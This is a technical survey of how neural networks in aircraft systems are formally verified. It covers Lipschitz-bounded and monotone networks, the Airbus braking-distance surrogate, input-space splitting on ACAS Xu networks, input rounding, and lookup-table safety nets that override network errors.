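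### Limiting how fast the output can change

A limit on the network's Lipschitz constant protects every input. A function f has the Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖∞ for all x and x′.

Ordinary training doesn't keep the network's Lipschitz constant small, but developers can limit it layer by layer, because the whole network's constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron, and a ReLU's constant is 1. Developers can therefore keep the network's constant below a chosen L by scaling down the weights whenever they grow too large.

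For a classifier, the limit turns the output margin into a certified radius. Let m(x) be the gap between the best and second-best scores, and let each score have the constant L. If no input variable changes by more than r, the best score falls by at most L·r and any rival rises by at most L·r. The answer therefore cannot change for any r below

m(x) / (2L).

A single run of the network gives m(x), so the radius is available for every input in flight, without a verifier.

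The certified radius can be smaller than the true one. Suppose a classifier gives "alert" the score |x| and "no alert" the fixed score 0.5. At x = 0.9 the margin is 0.4, so with L = 1 the formula gives a radius of 0.2, but the answer does not change until x has moved by 0.4. The gap arises because the formula allows for both scores changing, and here one is constant. If the two-neuron network computes |x|, multiplying the layers' constants gives L = 2 instead of 1, and the certified radius shrinks to 0.1.

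A strict limit can also make the network less accurate. A network with L = 0.5 cannot reproduce |x|, because |x| rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and the network's output can rise by only 0.5. Its error must therefore reach at least 0.25 somewhere in that range. The Airbus stress surrogate could have the same problem where loads partly cancel.

In a classifier, halving all the scores halves both L and the margin, so the radius stays the same. Training has to widen the margins relative to L, which is difficult where examples of different classes lie close together. Leino and colleagues mention variants that decline to answer when they cannot certify an input, but an aircraft then needs another source for the answer. The LipSSD runway detector also limits L, but the attacks used to test it do not certify a radius.

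### Monotone networks

If a neuron has non-negative weights and a non-decreasing activation function, its output cannot fall when an input rises. A network made up entirely of such neurons has the same property, so it is monotonic. If the output should fall as an input rises, as remaining life does with wear, developers can negate that input before feeding it to the network. Inputs without a required direction can have first-layer weights of either sign.

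The sign constraint can exclude some monotone functions. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, point out that non-negative weights and ReLUs always give a convex function, whose slope never decreases. Such a network cannot follow a curve that rises and then levels off. Suppose the correct output rises steadily from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.5, then stays at 1 until x = 1. A convex function's value at 0.5 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 1, so the network's error must be at least 0.25 somewhere.

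Gauffriau and colleagues therefore use the S-shaped function tanh. Networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous non-decreasing function as closely as required, given a suitable activation function and enough layers. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) cites other monotone designs from 1997 onwards.

### The braking-distance surrogate

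Airbus's braking-distance surrogate must be monotonic, and its error must be limited on one side. The surrogate estimates the distance an aircraft needs to stop after landing, so that an on-board system can warn of a runway overrun. Engineering models validated by authorities can calculate this distance, but they need too much memory and computing time to run on board. If the surrogate's estimate is too short, the crew may land on a runway where the aircraft cannot stop, while an estimate that is too long may lead them to abandon a safe landing. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) therefore treats the surrogate as safe when it overestimates the reference model's distance.

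The simplest way to guard against underestimated distances is to add a fixed distance to every prediction. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, show how to choose that distance and what it guarantees. They run the trained network on a separate calibration set, find its largest underestimate t, and add t to all later predictions.

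The guarantee is statistical. Bernstein's inequality bounds the unknown probability of an underestimate by the share of underestimates in the sample plus a small term that shrinks as the sample grows. The usual form requires the surrogate to be fixed before the sample is drawn, but here the shift t depends on the sample. Ducoffe and her co-authors therefore prove a bound that holds for all shifts at once.

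Ducoffe's 2022 presentation gives results for 544,000 training points, 181,000 calibration points and 181,000 test points. Ordinary training gave a mean squared error of 5.3, but the network underestimated the distance at 55 per cent of the test points. After the shift, the estimated probability of an underestimate was at most 1 in 100,000. The proved upper bound on this probability was 4 in 10,000, with a 10⁻⁹ risk that the bound was false because the calibration sample was unrepresentative.

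The shift reduced accuracy considerably, raising the mean squared error to 112 for one network and 142 for another. Training with an estimate of the shift included in the loss lowered the error to 94. The root-mean-square error was then still about 9.7, up from about 2.3 without the shift. Ducoffe does not state the units.

The sample size limits how strong such a guarantee can be. If a fraction p of all inputs needed a shift larger than t, the chance of missing all of them in n calibration points would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 10⁻⁹ with n = 181,000 gives p ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the published bound is somewhat cautious. But a bound a thousand times smaller would still require about a thousand times as many points.

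The probability also depends on how the inputs were drawn. Ducoffe notes that a uniform sample is meaningful only if its range is well chosen, and that authorities require a range wider than actual operations. The bound could also hold even if the surrogate underestimated throughout a region making up 0.04 per cent of the sampled conditions. An aircraft that regularly landed in those conditions would then get an unsafe estimate each time it did so.

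### Overestimation without exceptions

Gauffriau and colleagues remove the element of chance by assuming that the reference function f is non-decreasing, for example because a higher speed never shortens the braking distance. They divide the input range into boxes, each with a lowest corner a and a highest corner b, and train a monotone network g to satisfy g(a) ≥ f(b) for every box. Then, for any x in the box,

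g(x) ≥ g(a) ≥ f(b) ≥ f(x).

The first step follows from the structure of the network, the second from a check at one point per box, and the third from the assumption about f. A finite number of checks therefore proves that the network overestimates f everywhere. If a check fails, developers can enlarge the network and train it again.

The method overestimates f more when the boxes are large. Take f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1. With two boxes, g(0.5) must be at least f(1) = 1, although the true value is 0.25. With ten boxes, g(0.5) only has to be at least 0.36. But dividing each of six variables into ten gives a million boxes, so Gauffriau and colleagues also test a method that uses smaller boxes where f changes quickly.

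They applied both versions to an aircraft simulation with six inputs. The paper does not name the quantity, but Ducoffe presents the same results under braking distance:

| Network | Test points overestimated | Root-mean-square error | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.1% | 3.3 | no |
| Ordinary, trained on values raised by 300 | 100% | 302.6 | no |
| Monotone, even grid of boxes | 100% | 309.3 | yes |
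| Monotone, adaptive boxes | not reported | 445.7 | yes |

The guarantee increased the error almost a hundredfold. Most of the increase seems to come from the boxes, not from the sign constraint. On the even grid, the required values exceeded the true ones by 262.7 on average, before any error from the network. An even grid of 150,000 points over six variables has only about seven values per variable, so the boxes are large.

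The second row makes the accuracy lost to the proof look smaller than it is. An ordinary network with an error of 3.3 would probably need a shift far smaller than 300 to overestimate every test point. Gauffriau and colleagues call the results acceptable for the application, but they give no units. If the figures are in metres, an extra 300 metres would rule out many safe landings. The network stores 17,088 numbers, about a tenth of the size of the data set.

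The proof fails if the reference function falls anywhere as an input rises. It also compares the network only with the reference model, so it doesn't show that that model predicts how a real aircraft brakes on a wet runway.

Airbus has also checked for overestimation without constraining the network's weights. In the procedure Ducoffe presents, the open-source tool decomon computes linear bounds on the network's output in each part of the input range. The reference function is monotonic, so its values there can be bounded without further runs of the slow model. If the network's lower bound exceeds the reference function's upper bound, the network is proved to overestimate throughout that part. The tested network was highly conservative, and Ducoffe suggests using the bounds to reduce the excess.

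These checks need tight bounds. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a 2025 talk by Urban at Airbus, demonstrates this on a toy network with 12 hidden neurons. Its six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope, all scaled to between −1 and 1. The network compares its estimated distance with a runway length of 2,500 and should always advise landing. Interval bounds allow a distance of up to about 5,586, so the proof fails. This is a false alarm, because the true maximum, calculated from the weights on the slides, is only about 1,864.

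### Mapping where monotonicity holds

A surrogate that always overestimates the distance could still predict a shorter distance when a brake fails. A network with the right sign constraints cannot do this, but an unconstrained network may be more accurate. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures how much of the input space contains violations of the monotonicity rule. Its method also handles discrete inputs, such as whether a brake works, which have no slope for a verifier to examine.

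The method encodes the rule and its violation as mixed-integer problems and solves them region by region. A region may satisfy the rule throughout, break it throughout or contain both. The regions that break it throughout give a lower limit on the share of the space where the rule fails. Adding the mixed regions gives an upper limit, and dividing them further narrows the gap between the two limits.

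Suppose the two-neuron network, which computes |x|, must be non-decreasing between −1 and 1. It violates this requirement for negative x and meets it for positive x. If the interval is split into three equal regions, the left one fails, the right one passes and the middle one is mixed, so the failing share of the interval is between one third and two thirds. Splitting the middle region at zero shows that the share is exactly one half.

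According to Ducoffe, the analysis of the braking-distance network took less than ten hours on a laptop. The analysis only works on networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU. A different method or an approximation would be needed for softsign, which Ducoffe describes as common in avionics code, and for tanh, which Gauffriau and colleagues used.

The map shows developers where they could exclude inputs from the operational design domain or use another calculation, but it doesn't correct the network. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) expect that future regulations may make formal verification of monotonicity mandatory. Sign constraints would satisfy such a rule everywhere, while an unconstrained network would need either a map without failing regions or a safe way to handle those regions.

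## What is gained by dividing the input space?

Dividing a network's input space can bring tighter proofs, a map of where engineers can trust the network, and smaller networks that each serve one region. The first two improve engineers' knowledge of the network without changing it. The network becomes safer only if engineers act on the map, for instance by retraining the network where it failed, excluding a region from the operational design domain, or letting a stored table override the network in that region.

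The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the simplest example of how dividing the input space can tighten a proof. For x between −1 and 1, interval analysis gives an upper limit of 2 on the output. Splitting the input range at zero lowers this limit to 1, which is enough to prove that the output is at most 1.5 without changing any weights. A split at c gives an upper limit of 1 + |c|, so any split between −0.5 and 0.5 is enough for this proof.

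### Splitting until the proof succeeds

A verifier does not know in advance where to cut, so it cuts wherever its bounds fail. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that several older solvers, including Reluplex, are special cases of this branch-and-bound scheme. Applied to inputs, it keeps a list of boxes that starts with the whole region:

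1. The verifier takes a box from the list and computes bounds on the output.
2. If the bounds meet the requirement, it accepts the box.
3. Otherwise it runs the network at a point in the box, such as the centre. If the output breaks the requirement, it rejects the box and reports the point as a counterexample.
4. If neither step settles the box, it cuts the box in two along one input variable and puts both halves on the list.

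A verifier used only to decide whether a property holds across the input space stops at the first counterexample. To map where the property holds or fails, it continues checking the remaining boxes. It stops splitting boxes once they reach a minimum size, so some remain undecided.

Bunel and colleagues illustrate verification with a network that computes −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) for two inputs between −2 and 2. The property to prove is that the output always exceeds −5. Interval bounds on the whole square give a lower bound of −8, which is too low to prove it. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 raises the lower bound to −6 on each half, and cutting both halves at x₂ = 0 raises it to −4 on every quarter, which completes the proof after three cuts.

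In this example the two inputs are interchangeable, but usually the choice of variable affects the cost. The simplest rule is to cut the widest side. It takes almost no computation but, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out, ignores how the network depends on each input. Another rule multiplies the width Δxₖ of each side by an upper limit Uₖ on the output's slope in that direction, and cuts the side with the largest product

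sₖ = Uₖ · Δxₖ.

ART, the certified-training method described above, uses a similar product. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) objects that the limit on the slope may be far too high, and that the bounds are loose because of the ReLUs, not because of steep slopes. The function

f(x₁, x₂) = 100·x₁ + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂)

illustrates the objection. Let x₁ lie between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and require an output of at most 101.5. Interval bounds allow 102. One cut at x₂ = 0 lowers this to 101 and completes the proof. But the product is 100 for x₁ and only 2 for x₂, so the rule cuts x₁ six times before it turns to x₂.

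Rules that use more computation estimate the bounds after every possible cut and choose the one that improves them most, as *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) ranks the variables by how much each contributes to the size of the output bounds, and reports that this works better on ACAS Xu than a rule based on the local slope.

Cuts can also run at an angle to the axes. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example of a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x + ReLU(y − x). The ReLU switches along the diagonal y = x. However small the boxes become, some still contain part of the diagonal and have a computed upper bound on the output slightly above 1. A verifier that cuts only parallel to the axes therefore never proves that the output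 is at most 1, but a single cut along the diagonal makes the proof possible. Cuts parallel to the axes would be enough if the required limit were even slightly above 1.

Hjort and Rezine's tool divides the input space with slanted cuts, while ReluVal cuts parallel to the axes. On the ACAS Xu requirements, their tool examined fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5 per cent of cases. In one case, it proved 64 pieces where ReluVal needed 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6 per cent of cases, because it has to solve linear programmes for every slanted cut. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor measure of running time when comparing different methods.

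### Maps of ACAS Xu networks

The simplest way to divide the input space is with an even grid. *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from MathWorks, the maker of Matlab, divides each of one network's five inputs into 12 pieces, which gives 248,832 boxes. For each box, the program computes the advisory at the centre and tries to prove that every point in the box receives the same advisory. The program took 16 seconds and succeeded for 88,334 boxes, or 35.5 per cent of the input space.

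The advisory in all those boxes is "clear of conflict", so the map contains no proved region where the network advises a turn. The other 64.5 per cent may also include stable boxes, because the program uses incomplete bounds and found no counterexamples. A finer grid increases the proved share, but slowly. With eight pieces per input, the program proved about 18 per cent of the boxes, and doubling that share took 7.6 times as many boxes.

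An adaptive mesh saves work by splitting only the boxes that are not yet proved. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh* fixes both speeds and sets the distance to 15,000 feet, varying only the two angles. The program used 45,565 boxes to prove that the advisory is constant within each box over 99.0 per cent of this slice. An even grid of the smallest boxes would need 512 × 512 = 262,144. A workshop version, MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Using Adaptive Mesh*, always splits the angle with the wider range and reached the same share with 53,973 boxes. The verifier α,β-CROWN can split inputs similarly, and the MathWorks settings for ACAS Xu enable this.

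The 99.0 per cent applies to a slice covering one distance and one pair of speeds, so it is not an improvement on the 35.5 per cent. The expected answer also comes from the network itself, so the proofs show only that the advisory is constant. Even so, engineers could use the map, which revealed a small enclosed area between "weak right" and "clear of conflict" where the network advises "strong right". MathWorks suggests further analysis or retraining there, but reports no retrained network.

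A grid can also separate two nearly identical inputs into different boxes. To cover such pairs, MathWorks proposes 32 overlapping grids, shifted by half a box in every combination of the five directions. Any two inputs less than half a box apart in each variable then share at least one box. However, the published code shifts the grids by a whole box, so the extra grids only repeat boxes of the first. This would explain why the largest possible change in the scores came out the same, about 206,000, after an eight-minute run.

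### Regions drawn from the data

The input space can also be divided into boxes based on the training data. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the variant for small uncrewed aircraft. They grouped neighbouring points of the lookup table that have the same advisory, then divided each group into boxes containing only points from that group. The median network had about 71,000 boxes for more than 810,000 training points, which reduced the number of verifier calls roughly tenfold. Building the boxes took up to 12 hours per network.

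The team then sampled about 1 per cent of the boxes, 36,375 in total, from 45 networks. They used Marabou to try to prove that the network gives the table's advisory throughout each box. If Marabou found a counterexample, the program cut the box into four along its widest sides, and repeated this until each side was 5 per cent of that variable's full range. Any box of that size that still had a counterexample counted entirely as a failure.

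The median network was robust in 99.66 per cent of the volume examined, and 41 of the 45 networks exceeded 95 per cent. The worst reached 67.03 per cent, and every network had counterexamples. A typical query took 3 seconds. All but 98 boxes finished within 20 minutes on four processor threads, and the last three needed 96 threads.

Irfan and colleagues compare each network with the table, so their result is stronger evidence than a constant advisory alone would be. But the boxes end at the outermost points of each group and deliberately leave out the gaps between groups, where the advisory changes, because no classifier is robust there. The 99.66 per cent is therefore not a share of the whole input space, and the method would miss a misplaced border if the error lay within a gap. The paper does not report that developers used these maps to correct a network.

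DeepSafe, an earlier method, uses round regions. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, started from 2.66 million labelled inputs for one ACAS Xu network. They applied k-means, a standard program for grouping nearby points, again and again until every group had a single advisory. This produced 7,100 groups with more than one point. Each group's region is centred on the mean of its points, and its radius r is their average distance from that centre. The team gave the 40 densest groups to Reluplex, with a limit of 12 hours each:

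| Result | Groups |
|---|---|
| No other advisory possible | 18 |
| Some other advisories ruled out, the rest undecided | 9 |
| Undecided | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

The paper does not account for the remaining four. Of the six groups with counterexamples, two had none left when the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds had to match values typical of the group. The developers of ACAS Xu accepted the counterexamples in the other groups as genuine errors but considered them unimportant border cases.

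Each of the 18 proofs covers only about 5 per cent of the ball of radius r. The groups use straight-line distance, which Reluplex cannot represent, so Gopinath and colleagues instead limited the sum of the absolute changes in the five inputs to r, which gives a smaller region.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, later reported 177 proved regions for ACAS Xu. All wrong advisories were ruled out in 125 of these regions, and particular wrong advisories in the other 52. They propose guards that detect inputs outside the proved regions during operation and trigger a fail-safe action. The regions would then serve as a safety measure, but the ACAS Xu results do not include a test of the guards.

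Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant can avoid the long search. According to *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021), a network built this way certifies a comparable property in a single run, without hours of computation. At ε = 0.01, it was both correct and certified on 74.9 per cent of inputs labelled by a public ACAS Xu network. Its ordinary accuracy was only 85.8 per cent.

### Rounding the inputs to a finite grid

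Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, change the system so that it has only finitely many cases. They put a rounding step q in front of the network f, and the aircraft then uses

f_q(x) = f(q(x)).

All inputs that round to the same grid point receive the same output, so running the network once at every grid point checks every output it can produce. This works for any kind of network. If the check runs on the same software and hardware that the aircraft uses, rounding errors in the arithmetic cannot invalidate it.

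Jia and Rinard trained two networks on a modified HCAS table. The grid has 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and four for each speed, or 860,672 states in all. They compared their method with ReluVal on the requirement that a nearby intruder should reverse a previous "weak right":

| | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
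| ReluVal, one requirement | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Rounded inputs, the requirement's 60 states | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Rounded inputs, all 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

The last row is the most useful, because one pass over the grid can check any number of requirements. Rounding made the network only about 2 per cent slower in operation.

But the programs in the table prove different claims. ReluVal analyses the continuous network, while the enumeration applies only if the aircraft rounds its inputs. The enumeration must also include every grid point that inputs in the region round to, even if the point is just outside the region. The requirement allows a bearing θ of −0.4, which rounds to −0.471, and the count of 60 suggests that the check left out −0.471.

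The rounding is also coarse, with neighbouring angles 9 degrees apart, and the advisory can jump halfway between them. Sensitivity to small changes therefore remains, but only in known places, which a program could list in full by comparing neighbouring states. Jia and Rinard consider the coarse rounding acceptable because the lookup table gave effective advice in simulation when the system used the nearest grid point. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extend rounding to whole encounters and warn that it can work only with few inputs.

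### Growth of the cost with the number of inputs

Dividing the range of each of d inputs into k equal pieces gives kᵈ boxes. Five inputs with ten pieces each give 100,000 boxes, which would take less than 7 seconds at the MathWorks example's speed of about 15,500 boxes per second. With the same ten pieces each, 10 inputs would take about a week and 20 inputs about 200 million years. For Boeing's obstacle classifier, cutting the range of each input value in two would give 2¹⁹⁵⁰⁷⁵ boxes, a number with 58,724 digits.

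Adaptive splitting only postpones the problem. Even if the bounds are good enough that only boxes touching a change of advisory stay open, halving every side halves the open volume but multiplies the number of open boxes by 2ᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of inputs being split. That factor is 2 for a slice with two angles and 16 for all five ACAS Xu inputs, which is one reason the slice was much easier to map.

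For images, verifiers usually split on whether individual ReLUs are active or inactive, which scales better than splitting the input space, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). However, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that input splitting works with any activation function. This matters for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, for which splitting neurons does not give a complete method. Developers can also divide the ranges of a few physical quantities that determine the image, such as brightness or the aircraft's distance from the centre line, instead of the ranges of its pixels.

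### One network per region

Dividing ACAS Xu into 45 networks made each decision faster and changed the model itself. Irfan and colleagues used 50 networks for the small-aircraft variant, each with five layers of 30 neurons. Together the networks occupy 792 kB, about 2,600 times less than the lookup table they approximate, and their advisory matches the table's in 94.4 per cent of states. Division also revealed that a constant could replace five of the networks, because the table's advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the time τ to loss of vertical separation is 101 seconds.

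The disadvantage is that the system switches networks at the borders between regions. In the system that Irfan and colleagues analyse, τ is rounded down to the nearest listed value, so the aircraft switches from the 40-second network to the 60-second network when τ rises from 59.9 to 60 seconds. The two networks have separate weights, and training does not require their outputs to match. Proofs that each network is robust in its five remaining inputs do not cover this switch, so a tiny error in τ could still change the advisory.

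Developers can close this gap by checking the same box on both networks. If a verifier proves that both give the same advisory throughout the box, an error that moves τ across the border cannot change the advice there. For a surrogate that returns a number, the verifier can analyse both networks together and bound the difference between their outputs. None of the ACAS Xu studies described here reports such a check.

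Two networks can disagree without either being wrong. The networks for different previous advisories differ by design. The networks for neighbouring values of τ may differ because the table does, since less time to loss of separation can require a stronger turn. Developers therefore need to compare each jump between networks with the corresponding jump in the table before retraining a network or smoothing the transition.

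## Can a lookup table cover the inputs on which the network is wrong?

A lookup table can cover these inputs for small collision-avoidance networks, which have few input variables and a complete reference table to compare them with. The lookup table, or safety net, stores the reference table's answers for the inputs on which the network is wrong or a verifier could not prove it right. In flight, these answers override the network's. The network still makes the same errors, but the combined system prevents them from reaching the aircraft.

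### Building and using a safety net

Developers do the first three steps before flight, and the aircraft's computer does the last two each time it needs an advisory:

1. The developers train a network on the reference table.
2. A program compares the network with the table, either at every grid point or throughout every box between grid points.
3. Wherever the two disagree, the program stores the table's answer.
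4. In flight, a check module searches the store for the current input. If the input is there, the system returns the stored answer.
5. Otherwise the network computes the answer.

This design makes incomplete verifiers more useful. An undecided box leaves a gap in an ordinary proof, but here developers can store it with the boxes that failed, which takes some extra memory. The verifier must still be sound, because the store would leave out any box wrongly marked as proved.

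The two-neuron network, which computes |x|, shows how the two kinds of comparison differ. Suppose a system alerts when the network's output exceeds 0.7, and the reference table has five grid points:

| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference table | alert | alert | clear | clear | alert |
| Network | alert | clear | clear | clear | alert |

If the program compares grid points, it finds one error and stores "alert" for x = −0.5. In flight, the system first rounds each input to the nearest grid point, so an input of −0.4 becomes −0.5 and causes an alert.

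If the program compares boxes, it checks the four intervals between neighbouring grid points. An interval passes if every network output within it matches the table's output at one of the two ends. The interval from −1 to −0.5 fails because the table gives "alert" at both ends, but the network gives "clear" from −0.7 upwards. The other three pass, so the store holds one interval. In both versions, the network still outputs "clear" at −0.5, but the system no longer uses that output.

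### A safety net made of boxes

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety net for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu. The team, which included Airbus engineers, considered only τ = 0 and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder. They argued that these speeds are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft lead to similar decisions. The remaining inputs were the distance and two angles, and the table's grid divided their ranges into 304,000 boxes.

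For each box B, the requirement was

advisories of the network on B ⊆ advisories of the table on B,

where the set on the right contains every advisory that the table gives at a corner of the box. In 87 per cent of the boxes this set has only one member, so the network must give that advisory throughout.

The bound-propagation method DeepPoly first checked every box, which took about 15 minutes for each of three network designs. Two complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then took between 48 and 63 hours per design to check the boxes that DeepPoly had left undecided. The undecided boxes lay mainly where the system orders a turn.

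According to Christensen and colleagues, the two designs that the 2021 team selected agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. These rates are less impressive than they look, because 95 per cent of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict", and a program that always gave this answer would match the table equally often there. Below 5,000 feet, only 15 per cent of the advisories are "clear of conflict", and the networks' accuracy fell as the intruder came closer. The aircraft therefore needs the safety net most at close range, where a wrong advisory is most dangerous.

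The published sizes of the stored tables conflict. Christensen and colleagues cite 162 kB for a design with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 39 kB for one whose layers become narrower. The text of the 2021 paper gives 4.1 and 4.0 kB for its two selected designs, and 974 kB for the original ACAS Xu networks. Damour and colleagues allow 24 bytes per box, so 162 kB would hold 6,750 boxes and 4.1 kB only about 170. The larger figures seem more plausible, because retrained networks in later work from the same group still failed in thousands of boxes. All the figures are below 1 MB, but the 24 bytes hold only the coordinates of two opposite corners of a box, so storing the advisories would take more memory.

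The later work comes from a chair at ANITI, an artificial-intelligence institute in Toulouse. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, compares networks trained in different ways on the same 304,000 boxes, and then on about 36 million boxes that also cover the range of both speeds. "Lipschitz-limited" in this table refers to networks built with deel-lip, a software library that limits the Lipschitz constant:

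| Networks | Proved, fixed speeds | Time | Proved, all speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 5 days | no result | over a year |
| Adversarial training | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| Lipschitz-limited | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

Here the networks improved before any safety net was added. Adversarial training reduced the number of boxes without a proof from 49,330 to 17,977, so the lookup table could be almost two thirds smaller. Limiting the Lipschitz constant gave a slightly lower share of proven boxes but made verification far faster. But the slides do not separate boxes with a counterexample from undecided boxes, so part of the gain may come from easier proofs.

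The store grows quickly when it has to cover all speeds. Even with adversarial training, about 2.4 million boxes have no proof. A five-dimensional box needs ten coordinates, or 40 bytes, so the corners alone would occupy about 97 MB for a single value of τ. The 45 networks that cover every value of τ occupy about 3 MB. Developers could number the boxes and store a four-byte number for each, which would take about 10 MB instead.

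### A safety net made of grid points

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published an open-source safety net for HCAS and VCAS, along with the trained networks and the code. It builds on a sparse table format that Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues proposed in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (2024) for the points where networks fail.

Like Jia and Rinard's enumeration, the DLR program runs each network at every grid point, so it needs no verifier. It compares each advisory with the table's. Christensen and colleagues deliberately trained and tested on the same data, because the network only has to reproduce a finite table. The results were:

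| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of all stored tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

One MiB is 1,048,576 bytes. The size of the HCAS store follows from the other figures. The networks are wrong at 0.35 per cent of their grid points, and each stored point takes about 210 bytes:

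40 × 53,792 = 2,151,680 points,

2,151,680 × 0.0035 ≈ 7,530 stored points,

7,530 × 210 bytes ≈ 1.58 million bytes ≈ 1.51 MiB.

Rounding could explain the difference from the reported 1.54 MiB. The same calculation for VCAS, at about 280 bytes per point, gives 814,000 stored points and 217 MiB.

The search structure takes up most of those bytes. An HCAS point itself needs only 13 bytes, four for each of its three coordinates and one for the advisory, and a VCAS point needs 17. Christensen and colleagues estimate that this compact format would shrink the whole VCAS system to about 20 MiB, but they kept the larger format because it is easier to audit.

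Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. On a workstation processor, the combined system averaged 20 microseconds per advisory for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, while ACAS X updates its advisory about once a second.

### Which networks need the smallest store?

Christensen and colleagues also tested which design choices reduce the number of stored points. They combined three activation functions, four depths, five layer widths and two ways of encoding the output, and trained each combination five times.

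The output encoding had the clearest effect. A network can learn the score of every advisory, or it can use one-hot encoding and learn only which advisory is best, with a target of 1 for that advisory and 0 for the rest. One-hot encoding reduced the median share of stored points at least tenfold, especially in small networks. The two encodings also used different loss functions, which may explain part of the gain. In 2021, however, Damour and colleagues found that networks that learned the scores did better. Christensen and colleagues think the difference is due to architecture, because the earlier study tried one-hot encoding on only one wide network.

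ReLU networks needed fewer stored points than those using the smoother LeakyReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through, or GELU, a rounded version of ReLU. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU suits the abrupt steps between advisories, but did not test this. Networks with three to five hidden layers did best. Widening the layers beyond 50 to 100 neurons hardly changed the median but made the results vary more between training runs.

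The final systems use ReLU, one-hot encoding and 100 neurons per layer, with three hidden layers for HCAS and five for VCAS. For each network, the team kept the best of the five training runs. This does no harm here because the program checks the chosen network at every point, though it would bias a comparison of training methods.

The VCAS results are harder to explain. In the tests of design choices, VCAS had a median share of stored points 10 to 100 times lower than HCAS, but in the final system its average share is about six times higher. A few poor networks could raise the average without affecting the median. Christensen and colleagues expect a separate search for each network to save the most memory in VCAS, whose networks differ more in difficulty.

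For HCAS, they suspect that the errors come from how angles are represented. Bearings of −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of the input range. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine would remove this gap, but they have not yet tried it.

### Robustness near a change of advisory

Both studies promise agreement with the reference table, but they mean different things by it:

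| | Boxes (Damour and colleagues) | Grid points (Christensen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A verifier analyses each box | A program runs the network at each point |
| Input in flight | Used as measured | Moved to the nearest grid point |
| Permitted answer | Any advisory the table gives at a corner of the box | The table's advisory at that point |
| Coverage | τ = 0 and one pair of speeds | The whole HCAS and VCAS grids |

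The guarantee for boxes covers the continuous inputs that sensors deliver, but it is loose where the advisory changes. If the corners of a box have different advisories, the network may switch between them anywhere in the box, and more than once. In the two-neuron example, the table gives "alert" at −0.5, but the system returns "clear" at −0.499, because "clear" is permitted in the interval from −0.5 to 0. A tiny change in the input can therefore change the advisory, but only to one that the table gives for at least one corner of the box.

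The guarantee for grid points is exact, but it applies to other inputs only after rounding. As in Jia and Rinard's system, the advisory can change abruptly halfway between two points. A bearing of 4.4 degrees rounds to 0 and one of 4.6 degrees rounds to 9, so an error of 0.2 degrees can change the advisory if the table has different entries for the two points. Small errors away from these borders have no effect. Agreement at each point in the complete comparison does not show that neighbouring points have the same advisory, although Christensen and colleagues count the comparison as evidence of stability.

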